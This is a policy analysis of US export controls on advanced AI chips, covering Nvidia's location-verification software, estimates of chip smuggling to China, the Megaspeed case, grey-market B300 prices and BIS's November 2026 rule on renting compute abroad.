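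Fleet Intelligence runs on the customer's servers and sends data about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia operates, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It works with the H100, the H200 and newer chips, but only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support cryptographic proof that the hardware is authentic. The software therefore can't cryptographically verify the H200, the best chip that BIS licenses for China.

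Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given no start date for its location verification requirement and has not explained what happens to customers that refuse. The requirement does not cover resellers or companies that buy servers for their own use.

Malaysia has become a large market for AI servers but has little power to find out where they go. Its government has told data-centre operators with advanced chips to follow the American rules, but admits that it has no specific law against owners re-exporting the hardware, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). In late November the trade minister urged Nvidia, which is better informed about the servers than the government is, to name its Malaysian buyers and share its checks on them.

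BIS has limited staff to cover the rest of the world. In response, the Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The fines would also fund the programme. The bill would improve BIS's information, but each credible report would add to its workload.

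### What works now and what needs new hardware

Location software measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shanghai would take at least about 25 milliseconds to reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that chip tracking is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or Shanghai, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. Tracking also doesn't show who is using the chip over a network, and a well-resourced opponent might still fake a location.

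Ansari rated the readiness of 20 control methods in April 2026. The table combines some of those ratings with other assessments.

| Method | Readiness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting sites and counting chips | Available now | Needs staff and the owner's cooperation |
| Trade data and cloud providers' billing records | Available now | Billing records miss chips that owners use themselves |
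| Register of every chip and its owner | Needs engineering, no new science | Depends on owners reporting each transfer |
| Location checks by software | Needs engineering, no new science | Accurate to about 20 miles |
| Chips that resist tampering and measure their own use | Needs research | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread |
| Switching off diverted chips remotely | Needs research | Other governments are unlikely to accept it |

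The software is also cheap. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that inspections could begin immediately, but that remote checks need better protection against tampering by governments. They advise tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because many small sites may be able to train a model together.

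*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines which part of enforcement would fail first if governments began to worry about smaller amounts of computing power. Finding chips that are already hidden would become impossible first. Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Tracking new chips would still be feasible because so few factories make them.

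Existing data on who owns AI chips and where they are have large gaps. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to an owner, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming companies. That left 3.36 million with smaller or unknown owners. It could match only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so a government with inspectors and customs records could do better.

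The study assumes that governments have agreed on an inspection system, and it sets aside legal and commercial obstacles. Its findings are therefore a best case for BIS, which has to enforce its rules in countries that never agreed to such a system.

### How many chips have leaked

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. The public figures come from prosecutors, legislators and financial records, and most give a value in dollars instead of a number of chips. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. The office of Republican senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each.

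The table converts these sums into chips at two prices, $75,000 for a B300, including its share of the server, and $25,000 for an H100.

| Evidence | Value | Chips, if all B300s | Chips, if all H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan records in Shanghai | Up to $270 million | 3,600 | 10,800 |
| Eight networks | At least $800 million | 10,700 | 32,000 |
| Charges of March 2026 | At least $2 billion | 26,700 | 80,000 |

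The rows may overlap, so they cannot be added together. The second and third are minimums based on allegations, and the loan records may include equipment that the United States does not restrict.

The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips supply 22% of Chinese AI companies' computing power, which implies a much larger number of smuggled chips. Another 24% comes from chips rented abroad, so smuggled chips would make up about 29% of the computing power inside China (22 ÷ 76). Epoch attributes 1.12 million chips to China, and 29% of those would be about 320,000. This assumes that Epoch's total includes smuggled chips and that they are about as powerful as the others. If they are more powerful, the number is lower.

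A reasonable estimate is therefore between tens of thousands and about 300,000 smuggled chips. The high end is about six times what the Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-tier country license over three years, and more than three times the number of H200s that $2.4 billion, the value of Nvidia's licensed sales, would have bought. Even the low end would be enough for a large training cluster if one company held all the chips. The worry behind the worldwide quotas was therefore well founded, although the evidence is too weak to say whether quotas would have stopped the smuggling.

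### The Megaspeed investigation

The best-documented case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation. Washington blacklisted it and related companies, including its Malaysian subsidiaries, in late November 2026 because of the risk that advanced chips would reach unauthorised users. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

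That week Bloomberg reported that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had once claimed that such racks were too big to smuggle. A Chinese company had offered the rack as security for a bank loan, and the loan documents gave its serial number. The Business Times carried the story as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, which says that US officials believe the wider trade is worth billions of dollars.

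Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, traced it to a customer in Malaysia that had received it in late 2025. Gigabyte said that it had obtained every required permit and that its customers had promised in writing not to divert the servers. Reuters also found Chinese central bank records showing that linked companies had used up to $270 million of AI equipment to raise money. Much of that equipment was listed at the same site.

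The serial number made the rack traceable about a year after the sale, which is consistent with the argument for governing chips. But reporters found the rack, using financial records, and Gigabyte said American officials had not contacted the company. The written promises also failed to keep the rack out of China.

In late November, after the United States tightened its licensing rules for Southeast Asia, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Lawful buyers there now have to wait too. Better tracking could reduce these delays if it helped BIS and Nvidia identify reliable customers.

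### The price of a banned server

Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) collects prices that Reuters, the Financial Times and the South China Morning Post reported for a server with eight B300s. The table adds the Financial Times figure for October.

| Date | Price in China | In dollars, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $550,000 |
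| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | $950,000 |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million yuan | $1.1 million |
| October 2026 | Not given in yuan | $2.8 million |
| Early December 2026 | 22 million yuan | $3 million |

Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports servers offered for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. Most of these figures come from resellers' quotes. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* warns that some sellers may be middlemen or scammers with no server to deliver.

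The Shanghai loan provides a rough check on these prices. The bank lent 96 million yuan, about $14 million, against 72 chips, or roughly $190,000 a chip. Banks rarely lend more than the collateral is worth, so this suggests a price far above the $75,000 a chip costs abroad, unless the borrower also offered other collateral.

A high price in China shows that the controls restrict supply, since unlimited smuggling would push it down towards the foreign price. It doesn't show how many chips get through, because demand has grown too. A buyer with 100 million yuan could buy 25 servers in late 2025 but only four in December 2026.

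The hourly rent of a B300 in the United States fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November, while rents inside China rose nearly 10% from mid-November, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). At the American rent, $3 million would pay for eight B300s for about six years. A Chinese company that buys a server at that price presumably expects to have trouble renting one, partly because of the November rule on rented compute.

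### Who collects the scarcity rent

At the October prices, the gap was $2.2 million a server, or $275,000 a chip. Estimates of the foreign price vary. US listings for similar servers range from $770,000 to $1.2 million, which is $1.8 million to $2.2 million below a Chinese price of $3 million.

Neither government receives this money, apart from any fines. Washington collects nothing on a smuggled B300, because its 25% charge applies to licensed H200s. Nvidia and the assembler receive the ordinary price, and the rest goes to traders and to whoever already holds servers inside China. One trader claimed that people in the business earned around $15 million a month, equal to the price gap on about seven servers. If smugglers sold 10,000 B300s at the October prices, the gap would total $2.75 billion, more than Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in its latest quarter.

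Part of the gap covers real costs, chiefly the risk of losing the goods. If traders pay $600,000 for each server and lose a share p of them, they break even at a price of

$600,000 / (1 − p)

At a Chinese price of $2.8 million per server, smugglers could lose 79% of their servers and still break even, before counting other costs and the risk of prison. In late 2025 the Chinese price was probably too close to the foreign price to cover such losses. Stricter enforcement increases the losses, but it also makes servers scarcer, which raises the profit on each one that arrives.

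The United States could collect much of this rent by licensing B300 sales to China for a fee, but China would then have the chips the ban is meant to keep from it. A larger reward for informants would not have that drawback. Under the Senate's whistleblower bill, an informant would receive $10 million to $30 million from a $100 million fine, which is up to two months of the trader's claimed earnings.

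## Licensing rented compute, November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot lawfully buy an advanced chip can rent remote access to one in another country. US licensing rules did not clearly cover this until 19 November 2026. Since then, suppliers have needed a licence to send chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese firms.

### Why renting undoes a ban on sales

In the earlier example of 100 chips, officials gave every chip to companies B and C because A's use of them was harmful. Suppose B is a Malaysian data-centre company that would earn $30,000 per chip from its usual customers, and A would pay up to $50,000 to use one. If B rents its chips to A for $40,000 each over their working lives, both companies gain $10,000 per chip, and A does the same work as if it had bought them. The chips have not moved, so a location check would not detect the rental.

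Rented compute gives Washington a more usable threat than sold chips do, as long as it has authority over the data centre. The data centre can disconnect a tenant within a day, whereas a chip resold to Shanghai stays there.

In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of the resulting capacity for five to seven years. It considered such contracts legal, even for data centres in the United States.

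Estimates of how much compute Chinese firms rent vary widely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, gave a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, put the figure at about 1 million that spring, more than a third of China's AI compute. Its November estimate is about 1.2 million, a fifth of the total. The rented amount rose only slightly, so the lower share must come mostly from a much higher estimate of the compute in China. The new share is close to the Institute for Progress's 24%, although that figure covers only Chinese AI companies.

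Few overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants are known. Three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the tracked compute at these sites, according to ChinaTalk's calculation from Epoch AI data.

### Nvidia's 51% limit and the older rules

Nvidia has reportedly required its cloud partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. This does little to limit how much computing power Chinese firms can rent. A partner with 100,000 H100s could still rent 49,000 to them, and could rent them more as it added customers from elsewhere.

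The limit closely matches BIS's reading of its 2023 rule. In the preamble to the November rule, BIS wrote that an export has always needed a licence if a Chinese company was the purchaser or would use more than half of the data centre's compute remotely. It urged companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable, with good reason. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points to BIS's earlier advice that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) also did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop what they were doing.

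BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clear authority over cloud services. The House passed a version, but the bill never became law, so WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule. BIS responds by regulating what owners do with exported chips, over which it already claims jurisdiction.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips, or servers containing them, are going to a data centre abroad that gives restricted companies "a significant volume of computing power". Restricted companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,840). Renting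 that many would cost about $1.5 million a month at the May 2026 rate of $2.65 per chip per hour. The Diffusion Rule would have let one company import more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence, although that allowance covered purchases rather than rentals.

BIS adds up capacity across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two linked buildings. Data centres are linked if their network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If an operator has three unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 5 million TPP, they exceed the threshold only when combined. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not make clear whether to combine them.

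A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them needing a licence. It would have 7,000 chips, but it could not easily train one large model on them.

### Ownership, customers and changes of use

A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance counts as Chinese because its parent is Chinese. The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in the training, or provides models to it. If a European developer rents chips in Norway and sells a Chinese firm access to its model, the data centre could therefore need a licence.

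Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are by obtaining information about the data centre's own checks, including whether Chinese persons directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Without this presumption, a supplier would be safer if it did not ask about the customers.

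The licence requirement continues after delivery. If an operator starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese firm, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the chips do not move and the operator had no part in importing them. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement. The rule has no exception for foreign data centres that American companies run.

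### The February deadline and the exemption for recommender systems

Operators that were already serving Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Filing an application by then is not enough. If BIS takes 62 days, its average in 2025, an operator would have to apply by 17 December.

BIS exempts compute that a data centre provides only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. A company that relies on the exemption must give BIS the customer's name, the amount of compute and an account of its checks, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Katten notes that the preamble contradicts the exemption by suggesting that operators serving recommender systems may continue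 for 90 days but then need a licence.

The exemption could be large. DayOne runs the two biggest Johor sites and gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance. The same chips can both rank videos and train a chatbot, so BIS would need to know what software they run. Chris McGuire warned on ChinaTalk's podcast that a broad reading of the exemption could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

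### Chips for South-East Asia, Brazil and the Emirates

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the chips are for. BIS decides case by case and considers national security, how well the country controls its own exports, and how far it cooperates with American enforcement. A Malaysian bank's chances of getting a licence therefore depend partly on its government, which has no specific law against re-exporting the hardware.

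Suppliers to American-owned companies in these countries need no licence but must report the buyers, products, quantities and TPP each month, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

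The United Arab Emirates has separate terms, which according to Holland & Knight exempt only transactions between pre-approved parties. These terms continue Washington's practice of negotiating with the Gulf states individually. Hawkins (2026) reported in July, in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, that a new measure would let the Emirati government obtain many sensitive technologies, including AI chips, without a licence.

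### New duties for foundries and packagers

Chinese companies can also design their own chips and have TSMC or Samsung manufacture them. BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips are data-centre AI chips, which need a licence. But it had let manufacturers and packaging companies rebut this presumption, partly by certifying the finished chip's characteristics themselves.

The November rule removes two ways of overcoming the presumption for designers that are based, or have a parent company, in China, the five newly controlled countries or certain other countries. Such a designer must generally have BIS approval or qualify as authorised. Manufacturers and packagers now need a licence to ship data-centre AI chips for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised, wherever the chips are going.

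This also affects companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

### How much the rule could slow China

ChinaTalk modelled how many months the rental controls delay Chinese firms in reaching a given amount of compute. The model counts installed chips, including those rented abroad, in clusters of more than 2,000, because developers need large clusters to train the most advanced models.

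Rented chips make up about a third of this frontier-usable compute but a fifth of all Chinese compute, because they are in much larger clusters than China's domestic chips. The model's main result is that each additional ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would delay China by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028.

The share of rented compute that the rule stops depends on how much it covers, how much BIS licenses, and how much continues illegally. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule covers nearly all the visible large rentals. The table multiplies that estimate by illustrative figures for the share that BIS does not license and the share that does not continue illegally.

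| Case | Covered | Licensed | Leaked | Stopped | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 95% | 10% | 10% | 77% | 8 months |
| Moderate enforcement | 95% | 25% | 30% | 50% | 5 months |
| Moderate enforcement, broad recommender exemption | 45% | 25% | 30% | 24% | 2.5 months |

About half the spread in ChinaTalk's results comes from uncertainty about what share is stopped. The newsletter calls its figures illustrative, and its large revision since April is a reason to treat them that way. The model also leaves out the foundry changes, which could lengthen the delay.

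A delay in compute is a poor measure of a delay in AI capability, because Chinese developers can copy existing methods, train their models on the answers of stronger ones (distillation), or use stolen weights. ChinaTalk therefore expects the capability gap to be narrower than the compute gap. But even with a copied model, developers need compute to serve millions of users, and the threshold is low enough to cover large data centres that only run models.

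### First effects

Pressure from officials had some effect before the rule appeared. In early November, after American officials objected, Oracle dropped a deal that would reportedly have let Tencent rent 100,000 chips for five years. BIS had also returned applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in South-East Asia. Those chips would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese firms use abroad.

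The foundry changes had a faster effect. TSMC and Samsung began pausing chip shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually, but slow licensing could still disrupt Chinese phone production.

Rents for computing power have recently risen in China and fallen in America, as one would expect if Chinese firms were losing access abroad. But the American decline began earlier, and other companies were also trying to get rid of spare capacity.

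Operators could lose a lot of business. At $2.65 an hour each, 1.2 million H100s would earn about $28 billion a year, although long contracts usually cost less. An operator that finds another tenant loses only the difference in rent and the income from the weeks between tenants. Finding one is easier in a shortage than in the surplus of late November, and hardest for a company like DayOne that depends on one customer.

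New cloud contracts are likely to take longer to sign. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to need more information about their customers' customers than existing contracts provide. Katten advises operators to reserve the right to audit and disconnect tenants, and advises lenders to treat a breach of export rules as a possible default.

### Doubts about enforcement

Chinese firms can still rent computing power through intermediaries. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US criminal investigation, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and at one point planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. The disclosures would help officials find the chips but not identify who uses them.

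A larger gap is that the requirement applies only to exports and transfers abroad, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. If it doesn't, the rule may mainly move Chinese tenants from Johor to the United States, where officials could monitor them more easily but their models would train just as fast.

BIS also hasn't published criteria for approving rentals. It expects about 100 more applications a year and will review them case by case, whereas direct sales of the best chips to Chinese companies face a presumption of denial. An operator can't tell whether BIS will treat a lease to ByteDance like a sale to ByteDance or like ordinary business.

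Political support is mixed. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). But the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, while the Commerce Department has to enforce it, and critics accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of having stalled action against diversion. A week after BIS released the rule, Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, which made ChinaTalk doubt that Commerce would enforce it.

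The rule's first test is the February deadline. The stated penalty for operators without a licence is a restriction on future exports, which would hurt expanding data centres much more than those that already have all their chips. The rule does not specify whether an operator that keeps serving its existing Chinese tenants would also be making an unlicensed transfer.
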